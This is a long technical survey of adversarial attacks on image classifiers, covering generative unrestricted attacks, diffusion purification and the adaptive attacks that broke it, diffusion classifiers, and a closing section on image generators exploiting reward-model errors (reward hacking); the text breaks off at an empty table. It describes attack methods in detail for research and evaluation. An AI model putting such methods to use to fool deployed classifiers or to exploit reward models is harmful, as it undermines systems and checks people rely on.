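Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) showed in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* that a classifier trained to resist small perturbations can still fail when an image's colours change. They shifted the hue of every pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph by one amount and its saturation by another, leaving its brightness unchanged. They tried up to 1,000 random shifts per photograph, stopping when the classifier made a mistake. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, although the objects remained recognisable. The attack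 adjusted only two numbers, but the resulting pixel changes were far larger than those used in training, which were at most 8 levels per colour value. Turning a pure red pixel green, for example, changes two of its colour values by 255 levels.

An image generator can also alter an object's pose, shape and background, or draw a completely new one. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, therefore dropped the budget from the definition:

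$$\mathcal{A}_u=\{x\in\mathcal{O}:\;o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that people can label, $o(x)$ is the label people give, and $f(x)$ is the classifier's label. The definition covers every mistake on an image in $\mathcal{O}$, even an ordinary photograph, but it excludes the fooling images of 2014 because people see nothing in them to label. In practice, a test covers only the mistakes that its search method can find.

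### Searching inside a generator

Song and colleagues searched for such mistakes with a GAN that turns a random vector $z$ and a class $y$ into an image $g(z,y)$. To find an image that people read as class $y$ and the tested classifier $f$ reads as class $y'$, they adjusted $z$ to minimise

$$-\log f(y'\mid g(z,y))+\lambda_1\,d(z,z^0)-\lambda_2\log c(y\mid g(z,y))$$

The first term raises the tested classifier's confidence in the wrong class. The second keeps $z$ near a random starting point $z^0$, so that different starts give different images. The third keeps the image in the intended class according to $c$, a classifier trained along with the GAN.

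Two of the tested classifiers came with mathematical guarantees for handwritten digits. The stronger guarantee was that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a 0-to-1 scale, could cause errors on at most 5.8% of digits. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 misclassified images per digit and showed each to five online workers, who could also answer that it was not a proper digit. The majority chose the intended digit for 88.8% of the images overall, but for only 57.3% of those meant to show a 1. The guarantee covers only small changes to existing digits, so these results don't contradict it. The search kept only misclassified images, so 88.8% is not the classifier's error rate on generated digits.

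The search succeeded 85.2% of the time against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network, compared with 10.4% for the best published perturbation attack. Song and colleagues found that most of these errors did not carry over to an ordinary network of another design, which correctly classified 92.7% of the images that people had confirmed.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed an open contest with prizes. A defender's classifier would have to label each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers would have its code and weights and could submit any image. They would win if the classifier confused the two, for example by answering "bird" when every human judge saw a bicycle. The classifier could abstain on strange images, but it would have to label at least 80% of a private set of clean images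 correctly, which would stop defenders from always abstaining. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

A warm-up before the contest used three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that rotated and shifted images. An ordinary ImageNet network was only 1.6% accurate under one of the pixel attacks. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained network that scored 100% on all three, according to the contest's GitHub page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. According to the page, the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the contest itself. Good First Issue, an index of software projects, dates the last change to the code to September 2020 in its *unrestricted adversarial examples* entry, so the contest apparently never opened.

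The perfect warm-up score is therefore not evidence of robustness to arbitrary images. Brown and colleagues had expected many entries to work only against the three fixed attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later contest focused on large, visible changes that leave the object recognisable to people.

### Guidance towards two classes at once

GANs of 2018 could draw convincing digits and faces but struggled with ImageNet's variety. Diffusion models removed that limit, and classifier guidance supplied a ready-made way to search. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, steer each image towards one class for people and another for the classifier. A class-conditional generator draws a hen, for example, using classifier-free guidance. After each denoising step, the sampler adds the tested classifier's gradient for a wrong class $y_a$, such as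 "duck":

$$x^*_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2\,s\,\nabla\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})$$

This is essentially Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance step with a different class, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the sampler's fresh noise and $s$ is the guidance scale. If the generator is steered strongly enough towards "hen", the finished picture still shows a hen but the classifier labels it "duck". The early steps contribute little because the classifier can't classify very noisy images. AdvDiff also takes the gradient at the finished image, adds it to the starting noise and generates again.

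Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, built a similar tool named ScoreAG. It applies the classifier to the predicted clean image, as training-free guidance does, and it can alter a photograph $x^*$ as well as make new images. The sampler follows the sum of three gradients:

$$\nabla\log p_y(x_t)+s_x\nabla\log p(x^*\mid x_t)+s_{\tilde y}\nabla\log p_f(\tilde y\mid\hat x_0)$$

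The first term favours realistic images of the true class $y$, the second keeps the result close to the photograph, and the third favours the wrong class $\tilde y$. Setting $s_x$ to zero gives a new image. In one case, ScoreAG removed a small fish from a picture of a tiger shark, and the classifier then labelled the picture as another kind of shark. Pixel values changed by up to 188 levels, yet the picture looked natural.

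The attack's strength has to be limited to preserve image quality. On CIFAR-10, a scale of 0.125 for the wrong class substantially lowered the classifier's accuracy with little effect on FID. At a scale of 1, the classifier did worse than random guessing, but the images were visibly worse.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers

Both groups compared their images with conventional small perturbations of up to 8/255. The figures are the shares of images that the classifiers got wrong:

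| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AutoAttack | 95.1% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet, AdvDiff | 99.8% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, version of PGD | 100% | 28–32% |
| CIFAR-10, ScoreAG on photographs | 100% | 52–61% |

The ImageNet rows are for ResNet-50 networks, and the last column for CIFAR-10 covers four networks. Adversarial training helped against the diffusion-based attacks too, but much less than against small perturbations. The 92.4% figure probably overstates the effect of guidance, because adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers make many mistakes without any attack.

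The CIFAR-10 networks also ranked differently under ScoreAG than under small perturbations. The two larger networks kept 71% to 72% accuracy under small perturbations, compared with 68% for the two smaller ones. Under ScoreAG, the larger networks kept only 39% to 42%, while the smaller ones kept 45% to 48%. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, but a developer who chose a verifier from these four by its accuracy under small perturbations would have picked one of the larger networks, which were less accurate under ScoreAG.

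*Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) treats an attack as sampling from the product of two distributions, one favouring images that the classifier assigns to the wrong class and one favouring images that resemble the original. Sampling from the first alone produced indistinct shapes with an ordinary digit classifier and clear digits with an adversarially trained one. This further complicates tests of robust classifiers, because pushing a "3" towards "8" may actually draw an 8, or a mixture of the two. The classifier's answer would then be reasonable, but the test would wrongly count it as an error.

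To address this, they changed the second distribution. For digits, they trained a small generative model on shifted, rotated and stretched copies of the original, so that the attack could distort the digit without redrawing it. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a diffusion model on each photograph. They made the ImageNet images to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested them on other networks. At the weakest setting, the images fooled an ordinary Inception v3 58.1% of the time and an adversarially trained version 43.4% of the time. For EfficientNet-B7, the figures were 60.4% and 37.7%.

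### Finding errors with words

In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched over text descriptions instead of pixels. Their sentence template described an animal and left gaps for its number, colour, clothing and posture, and for the background and weather. Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image model, made the pictures, and a ResNet-101 sorted them into ten kinds of animal. A genetic algorithm kept and recombined the descriptions whose pictures the classifier most often got wrong. The search needs no gradients from either model. The classifier misclassified 85.7% of the resulting pictures, compared with 29.3% for random words and 1.0% for a plain request for the animal.

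Successful descriptions often contained the same words, including "green", "foggy", "humid", "stretching" and "wearing clothes". Zhu and colleagues combined such words into 12 new prompts without searching further, and the ResNet-101 misclassified 72.9% of the 48 resulting images.

They then searched Google for photographs, using phrases such as "a cat is stretching". The classifier got 21 of 50 wrong (42.0%), against 7 of 50 (14.0%) for photographs found with random words. A mistake on a generated horse may come from a malformed leg or an odd texture that real horses never have, but Midjourney had no part in making these photographs. The gap is unlikely to be chance, so at least some of the words point to real weaknesses of the classifier. The sample is still small, though, and fog makes a horse harder for people to see as well.

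These images also fooled other networks, unlike Song and colleagues' digits. Two adversarially trained networks misclassified 88% and 91% of the images made against a ResNet. This may be because the networks share a bias, since their training data included few animals in clothes or fog, or because some pictures didn't show the animal clearly.

### Who decides what the image shows

In a perturbation test, the altered image keeps the original photograph's label. A newly generated image has no such label, and the request given to the generator is a poor substitute because the generator may draw something else. Suppose that a generator draws the wrong thing in 6% of its images and that a classifier mislabels 2% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 images, 60 are wrong and about 19 are correct but mislabeled. If the classifier disagrees with the request on all 60 wrong images, about three quarters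 of the disagreements come from generator errors. Searching for disagreements can increase that share, because the search may produce images that no longer show what was requested.

Zhu and colleagues faced this problem. They took the true label from the prompt and added a term to the search that rewarded similarity, as measured by CLIP, between the image and the animal's name. Ten volunteers rated how much of the intended animal the images contained, on a scale of 1 to 10. The term raised the average rating from 3.3 to 8.1. But the volunteers did not label the images one by one, so the share of real errors in the 72.9% is unknown.

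Kollovieh and colleagues checked more carefully by asking 60 people to label 200 small CIFAR-10 images, with "I don't know" as an option. The majority was right on all 50 real photographs and on 94% of the photographs that ScoreAG had altered. It chose the requested class for 94% of new images made without adversarial guidance, but for only 70% of new images that had fooled the classifier, so about 30% of the classifier's apparent errors on those images were not clear errors. The altered photographs were an easier case because their average $L_2$ change was 0.68, not far above the usual limit of 0.5.

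Human checks in the other studies gave a wide range of results:

| Images made to fool a classifier | Kept the intended label |
|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, digits | 88.8% |
| Song and colleagues' method, rerun by Dai and colleagues | 57.5% |
| AdvDiff, digits | 89.8% |
| Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, digits | 92.6% |
| ScoreAG, altered photographs | 94% |
| ScoreAG, new images | 70% |

The two figures for Song and colleagues' method show how much the result depends on the procedure. Their workers picked a digit from a list, whereas Dai and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method, asked 20 people to spot images whose digit had changed. A majority vote also hides disagreement, because an image with 31 of 60 votes counts the same as one with all 60. Requiring unanimity, as Brown and colleagues did, would have excluded doubtful images, but also any mistakes the classifier makes on them.

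None of these label checks covers ImageNet, the source of AdvDiff's 92.4%, so that figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of real errors. Kollovieh and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because only experts can tell apart many classes in high-resolution datasets. Their ImageNet examples include a golden retriever that the classifier took for a cocker spaniel after the attack. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik asked people which of two ImageNet pictures a computer had modified. People wrongly picked the original 25% to 31% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These results don't show whether the labels were still correct, because an image can look modified and still plainly show a hamster.

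### Training on the images that caused errors

Classifiers can learn from these images, but they improve mostly on the kind of image they were trained on. Hosseini and Poovendran added colour-shifted photographs to an ordinary network's training set, which raised its accuracy under their attack from 5.7% to 69.1%. The retrained network's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 89.9%, compared with 93.6% for the original. Dai and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 1,000 AdvDiff images per class, which raised its accuracy under AdvDiff from 7.9% to about 32% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary digits. Adversarial training with PGD gave 79.2% accuracy under PGD but only 13.5% under AdvDiff.

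The attacker can also adapt. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that standard adversarial training quickly stopped Song and colleagues' attack, because their GAN stays fixed while the classifier learns. The same training did not stop a generator trained against the classifier. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik compare attack and defense to rock-paper-scissors, where success depends on guessing the opponent's move. They warn that training on every known attack would pull the training set away from ordinary images and probably lower accuracy on them.

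Generated images can also be mislabelled. If a developer labelled ScoreAG's new adversarial images with the class requested, about 30% would have a label that most people hadn't chosen.

Filtering out generated images with a detector is not a dependable alternative. Bagaria (2025), in *INSIGHT*, notes that such detectors perform much worse on compressed or shrunken images and on unfamiliar kinds of images. They also don't help rank generated images, since every candidate is generated.

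## 2022 to 2026: diffusion models as filters and as classifiers

Diffusion models can produce images that fool a classifier, but they can also help defend one. A developer can use a diffusion model as a filter that cleans an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier, or use the diffusion model itself as the classifier and work out the label from its denoising errors. Both designs use information about what real images look like, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that such information would make a system harder to fool.

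### Adding noise and removing it again

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a filter named DiffPure. It works in three steps:

1. Mix a moderate amount of Gaussian noise into the image. On CIFAR-10 they went a tenth of the way along the noise schedule.
2. Remove the noise with a pre-trained diffusion model, which adds a little fresh noise at each step as usual.
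3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The added noise should overwhelm the adversarial perturbation, and denoising should return the image to the distribution of real photographs. The classifier needs no retraining, and the filter isn't designed for a particular perturbation norm or size limit.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise steadily reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between clean images and attacked ones. But the theorem gives no rate, and the perturbation in a single image can remain easy to detect. If an attack changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 and the filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, someone who knew both the original and the attacked image could still tell which one the noise had been added to more than 99.9% of the time. The denoiser therefore has to remove most of the perturbation itself. A second theorem limits the distance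 between the purified image and the clean one, but the limit is never smaller than the perturbation, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, about 5 points higher than that of the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, its reported accuracy was between 41% and 44%, depending on the classifier.

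When Nie and colleagues removed the noise without adding fresh noise, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. It could also mean that randomness had weakened the attack, as in the gradient masking that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described.

### Attacks with correct gradients

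An adaptive attack on DiffPure has to pass the gradient back through about 100 runs of the denoising network, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation to approximate the gradient. Later researchers used checkpointing, which stores only the partly denoised images and recomputes the rest of each step when the gradient reaches it. This takes longer but gives the exact gradient.

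Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, used checkpointing and lowered the accuracy of a version of DiffPure that had a larger classifier from 71.29% to 44.53%. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, found that the earlier checkpointing programs also had mistakes. Some averaged the gradient over too few random purifications. Others could run the network at slightly different noise levels when computing the gradient, because of a rounding problem in a standard software library.

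Kassis and colleagues also objected to how researchers counted successes. Most had purified the final attacked image once and checked the label. Suppose an attacked image fools the system in 20% of random purifications. With a single test, researchers would usually count the system as robust to that image. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the defender purifies it ten times and takes a majority vote, the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time.

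The strict count, which treats an attack as successful if the defense fails even once, suits a spam filter that a sender can try repeatedly. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, warn that stopping at the first failed purification can overstate how well an attack works. They instead saved the attacked images and retested each one with 50 fresh purifications.

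All of these tests used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, though the classifiers and test images varied:

| Test of DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Chen and colleagues, exact gradients | 44.53% |
| Kassis and colleagues, one purification | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues, one purification | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, 50 purifications combined | 42.75% |
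| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten must be correct | 17.19% |

Three groups with separate programs measured the accuracy of a single purification at between 44% and 48%, so the original figure was roughly 25 points too high. The filter still helps, since an ordinary classifier would score close to zero, but adversarial training does much better. The last row may be the most relevant to someone searching through generated images, because a search that purifies each candidate once and keeps the highest score will favour images that happened to receive favourable noise.

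Kassis and colleagues then replaced the pixel budget with a limit on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed from a neural network's features. Their attack passes the image through a chain of small smoothing filters, with separate weights for each pixel, and optimises the weights. The resulting changes spread over neighbouring pixels, so random noise hides them less well. DiffPure's accuracy fell to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to zero on ImageNet with a vote over eight. *TARO* (2026), by another group, also reports 0.0% for a version of DiffPure under this attack, and higher accuracy for its own defence.

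The low-frequency result depends on LPIPS being a good measure of what people notice. Kassis and colleagues took their LPIPS limit from earlier work and showed example images, but the attack optimises against both LPIPS and the classifier, so a test with human viewers would have been better evidence.

### What the attack acts on

Kassis and colleagues argue that the denoiser used for purification is itself a neural network with errors, and that an attack whose gradient passes through it will steer it. The usual argument for purification instead treats the diffusion model as a fixed filter that returns any image to the natural distribution. Their theorem treats the denoiser's weights as if they depended on the input, although the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The proof establishes that the attack's gradient runs through the whole denoising path, but the evidence for how much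 damage an attack can do within a given budget comes from the experiments.

Chen and colleagues attributed the failures to the classifier instead. They observed that attacks couldn't make the diffusion model output an image of another class, but that some of the perturbation survived and fooled the classifier. In one of their tests, DiffPure kept 53.52% accuracy with an ordinary classifier and 69.92% with a classifier built from a diffusion model. The two explanations are compatible, because an attack can make the denoiser leave or add a pattern that people don't notice but that causes a particular classifier to mislabel the image.

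Other work also suggests that purification removes less of the perturbation than its name implies. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who knew the random draws and concluded that the method relies on randomness to evade attacks rather than on removing perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes. The purifiers rarely restored the original response, and more often smoothed the perturbation into a consistent direction.

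### Guidance from the attacked image

Adding too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, but adding too much can change the content of the image, such as turning a hen into a duck. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) explains that some researchers responded with guided purification, which adds more noise and then guides the denoising towards the input image to keep its content. Because the attacker has altered that input image, guidance strong enough to preserve the hen may also preserve some of the perturbation.

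The best-known version, GDMP, was less robust than DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with 16.8% accuracy under Kassis and colleagues' majority vote compared with DiffPure's 39.45%. On ImageNet the two were practically equal, at 32.83% and 32.81%. The two methods use different diffusion models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of guidance. The original test of GDMP hid the diffusion model's gradients from the attacker, which *NADD* (2026) calls unrealistic for an attacker with full knowledge.

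MimicDiffusion, published in 2024, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so no perturbed pixels enter the process directly. The paper reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. But the guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default. The original attack had therefore received no useful signal. When Kassis and colleagues supplied the missing derivatives, accuracy fell to 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and to 2.73% if every copy had to be classified correctly.

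### Choosing the label that explains the noise best

A diffusion model can also classify images by itself. One adds known noise to the image, runs the denoising network once with each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the most accurate prediction of the noise. If the image shows a hen, the network should predict the noise more accurately with the label "hen" than with the label "duck".

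The justification starts from Bayes' rule. If all classes are equally common,

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)}{\sum_j p(x\mid j)}$$

A diffusion model doesn't give $p(x\mid y)$ directly, because many different noisy paths could end in the image $x$, and the exact value is an integral over all of them. Jensen's inequality replaces the logarithm of that integral with a lower bound, which compares each denoising step of the model with the ideal one. Both steps are Gaussian, so the comparison reduces to a squared error in the predicted noise:

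$$\log p(x\mid y)\ge -L_y+C,\qquad L_y=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2\big]$$

Here $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level and $C$ is a small constant. Putting the bound in place of the log-likelihood gives

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac{e^{-L_y}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

This is a softmax with $-L_y$ as the logit. It is accurate if the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is small or the same for every class. Classifier-free guidance uses only the gradient of the same implicit classifier.

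In the earlier example, one number, $x_1$, has a mean of +1 for hens and −1 for ducks, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose $x_1=0.8$, $\alpha_t=0.5$ and the noise is 0.5. The noisy value is then about 0.92. An ideal network predicts noise of 0.15 given the label "hen" and 1.15 given "duck". The squared errors are 0.12 and 0.42, and the smaller error favors "hen". Averaged over all possible noise, the errors are 0.26 and 1.06. With a weight of 2, the log-odds of "hen" are $2\times(1.06-0.26)=1.6$, which is exactly right for this example and corresponds to a probability of about 83%.

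A single noise draw can favor the wrong class, though. "Duck" has the smaller error whenever the noise exceeds 0.8, which happens about 21% of the time. Diffusion classifiers therefore have to run the network many times. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) used 250 runs per class on ImageNet, or 250,000 runs per image across 1,000 classes.

### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

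Chen and colleagues tested how well a diffusion classifier resists attack. They found that a perfect diffusion model would in theory keep 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they defined "perfect" as having the lowest possible error on both the training and test images. Such a model has in effect memorised the test set, so it can classify a slightly altered photograph correctly because the photograph is still much closer to its own original than to any other. The real diffusion classifier kept only 35.94% accuracy under an attack budget of 8/255.

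To improve on this, they added a step before classification, called likelihood maximisation. This step changes each value in the image by up to 8/255 to lower the denoising error without using a label, which moves the image towards those to which the diffusion model assigns a higher likelihood. They called the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier. The table compares it, on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with a network adversarially trained on $L_\infty$ attacks. The last attack, StAdv, bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values independently.

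| Classifier | Unaltered | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_2$, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

The Robust Diffusion Classifier's main advantage is that it did well under all three attacks without training on any of them, whereas the adversarially trained network almost completely failed on StAdv. The diffusion classifier also led on CIFAR-100, with 53.12% against 42.67%, and narrowly on a nine-class version of ImageNet, with 58.40% against 56.64%. These tests used only 128 and 256 images.

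The 75.67% figure is somewhat uncertain because the main attack used approximate gradients. Likelihood maximisation takes five gradient steps, so an exact attack needs the gradient of a gradient, as with MimicDiffusion. Chen and colleagues avoided this by treating likelihood maximisation as if it left the image unchanged. They could compute exact gradients only for a one-step version. That version kept 69.53% accuracy under the exact attack and 69.92% under the approximate one, so the approximation weakened the attack very little in that case. They also tried attacks that searched for misclassified images with a low denoising error, which likelihood maximisation might not change. The classifier kept 77.54% accuracy against these.

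These checks are much better than those behind the original DiffPure result. Chen and colleagues also found that the gradients hardly varied between random draws, so randomness probably wasn't hiding a weakness. Still, the best-supported figure is the 69.53% from exact gradients. That is about the same as the adversarially trained network's 70.90%, since the 1.37-point gap is smaller than the standard error of about two points for a sample of 512 images.

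### Cost per image and guarantees

On one graphics card, Chen and colleagues measured these times for a CIFAR-10 image:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Ordinary or adversarially trained network | 0.01 |
| DiffPure | 0.60 |
| Diffusion classifier | 9.76 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier, first version | 12.26 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier, final version | 1.43 |

A plain diffusion classifier takes longer as the number of classes grows. At the same speed per class, classifying one image would take about 16 minutes with 1,000 classes instead of ten. The final version avoids this with a modified network that predicts the noise for all classes in one run.

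In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation without a new network. They gave every class the same noisy image. In the hen-and-duck example, part of the error comes from the noise alone, so it cancels when both labels are tested with the same noise. Eight noise levels were then enough to keep the accuracy. They also used a quick first pass to rule out most classes. Together, these changes cut the computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

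The 2024 paper also gives guarantees that no later attack can overturn. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's output can change as its input changes, but the certified $L_2$ radius averaged only 0.156. They got better results by adapting the classifier to noisy images and applying randomised smoothing. This method correctly classified 70.7% of CIFAR-10 images with a guaranteed radius of 0.5, about 6 percentage points more than the previous best. That radius is less than a third of the $L_2$ norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255, and certifying one image took about a billion runs of the network.

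Other methods use diffusion models only during training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains an ordinary classifier adversarially while aligning its internal features with those of a diffusion model. This improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the diffusion model does not slow the finished classifier.

### Are generative models harder to fool?

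Nguyen and colleagues' hypothesis has some support, most clearly from an experiment that Chen and colleagues ran while building their faster network. When they trained it with cross-entropy, it classified 82.48% of test images correctly but had 0% accuracy under attack, and the images it generated looked like noise. The same architecture became the final version of the Robust Diffusion Classifier when they trained it to imitate a diffusion model's noise predictions instead, so the robustness must come largely from learning to denoise.

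But a generative model isn't automatically robust. Chen and colleagues also attacked SBGC, an earlier classifier that computes likelihoods with a closely related kind of model. SBGC's accuracy fell from 95.04% on unaltered images to 0% under attack. JEM, which learns the joint probability of images and labels, was 8.20% accurate under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar weakness in a generative model of digits in 2014.

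Nguyen and colleagues had also suggested that a system could distrust a confident label when the image was improbable. A diffusion classifier doesn't do this, because its softmax depends only on the differences between the classes' errors, not on how large the errors are. The denoising error computed without a class label could serve as a separate warning, and Chen and colleagues tried it on damaged photographs. It detected blur and Gaussian noise well but fog and frost poorly. They didn't report a test on fooling images, the case Nguyen and colleagues had in mind.

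An attacker may also be able to manipulate such a warning. Some detectors of generated images measure a related quantity, how well a diffusion model can reconstruct a picture, and *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) describes adversarial examples against three of these detectors.

A diffusion classifier may also fail as a verifier if it comes from the same model that made the images, because it would share that model's errors. If the model has learned that hens have three legs, it will generate three-legged hens, and its denoising error on those pictures will be low. Robustness to small perturbations wouldn't correct this error. A diffusion model trained separately on other data would be a better check, provided it hadn't learned the same thing.

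## 2023 to 2026: training generators against a reward model

Generators trained to raise a reward model's score apply what they learn, including any way of exploiting the reward model's errors, to new prompts. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained a generator on just 45 prompts, each naming an animal, and its new style also appeared in pictures of other subjects.

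### How people's choices become a score

Many reward models for images are versions of CLIP. Developers show people two images made from the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fine-tune the model to give that image a higher score. A common formula links the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ to people's choices:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If image A's reward score is 1 point higher than image B's, people would choose A about 73% of the time. If it is 2 points higher, they would choose A about 88% of the time. People compare images from ordinary generators, so their choices hardly constrain the scores of images that an optimiser has made very different from these.

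Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of the same large CLIP model. ImageReward uses BLIP, another image-text model. Narrower rewards include an aesthetic predictor, which rates the image without using the prompt, an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects are present, and a text-recognition program, which checks the spelling of words in the image.

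These models differ widely in how well they predict people's choices. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, measured an accuracy of 60% for plain CLIP, 73% for HPS and about 88% for two newer models, ICT and HP. The same research group produced ICT and one of the two test datasets, which may favour ICT.

### Passing gradients through the reward model

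Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, treats the generator and the reward model as one long calculation. It adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ to maximise the average reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c,x_T}\big[r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta,c,x_T),c)\big]$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $x_T$ the starting noise. The gradient runs from the score back through the finished image and the denoising steps to the weights. To save memory, the researchers trained only LoRA weights, a small set of added weights, and left the original ones fixed.

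Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps worked worse than backpropagating through fewer, because the gradients grew too large. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model, using all the steps raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.303, while using only the last step raised it to 0.347. Two related methods differ mainly in where they stop the calculation. ReFL stops at a random late step and scores the predicted clean image, and AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of final steps.

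Clark and colleagues also trained a generator on PickScore and measured its HPSv2 score. The score rose to only 0.288, a gain less than a quarter as large as the one from training on HPSv2 directly. One might have expected a larger gain, since the two reward models started from the same network. The rest of the direct gain could come from a real difference in the preferences the two models learned or from errors specific to HPSv2, and the scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

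The trained generator improved in visible ways. A version trained on several rewards almost always drew a raccoon washing dishes when prompted for one, while the original did so less than half the time. But the trained version also drew detailed images when the prompt specified a simple style.

### Learning from scores alone

Reinforcement learning doesn't need the reward model's gradient. DDPO, introduced in 2023, treats each denoising step as a random choice whose probability the generator can compute. It makes the choices that led to high-scoring images more likely, using the identity

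$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability of generating $x$. The reward appears only as a number, so a program with no gradient can compute it.

Flow-GRPO (2025) applies a similar method to flow-matching models. Their usual samplers add no fresh noise, so it first switches to a sampler that does. It then generates a group of images for each prompt and compares each score $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

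$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give $\hat A$ values of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.302 give the same values. Training can therefore amplify noise in the reward model's scores when the images in a group are almost equally good.

Learning from scores alone usually takes many more images. Clark and colleagues' method raised the aesthetic predictor's score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO.

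### Is the gradient route easier to exploit?

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) traces this claim to a hypothesis in a 2024 paper by Zhang, Tzeng and others. In principle, gradient-based and score-only methods maximize the same average reward, so both can push a generator toward anything that raises it. They differ in what they find quickly, because a single gradient shows how to change every pixel value, while a score-only method has to generate images that happen to contain part of a useful pattern.

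In the earlier linear example, a chosen pattern moved the log-odds almost 400 times as far as random changes of the same size. To find such a pixel pattern, a score-only method would have to start from the tiny score differences that random changes make. It can easily find a bias towards particular colours or compositions, because these vary much more from one generated image to the next. Gradient access should therefore matter most for adversarial perturbations.

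Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FAIL*, tested both routes on FLUX.1-dev, an open flow-matching generator. They used three judges: HPSv3, a newer human-preference model; a reward model that they trained and then froze; and a discriminator that they kept retraining. Both of their own judges learned to tell the generator's output from 13,000 reference images made by a stronger Google model. UniGen and DPG measure how well images follow their prompts, and the last two columns come from reward models:

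| Judge and route | UniGen | DPG | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
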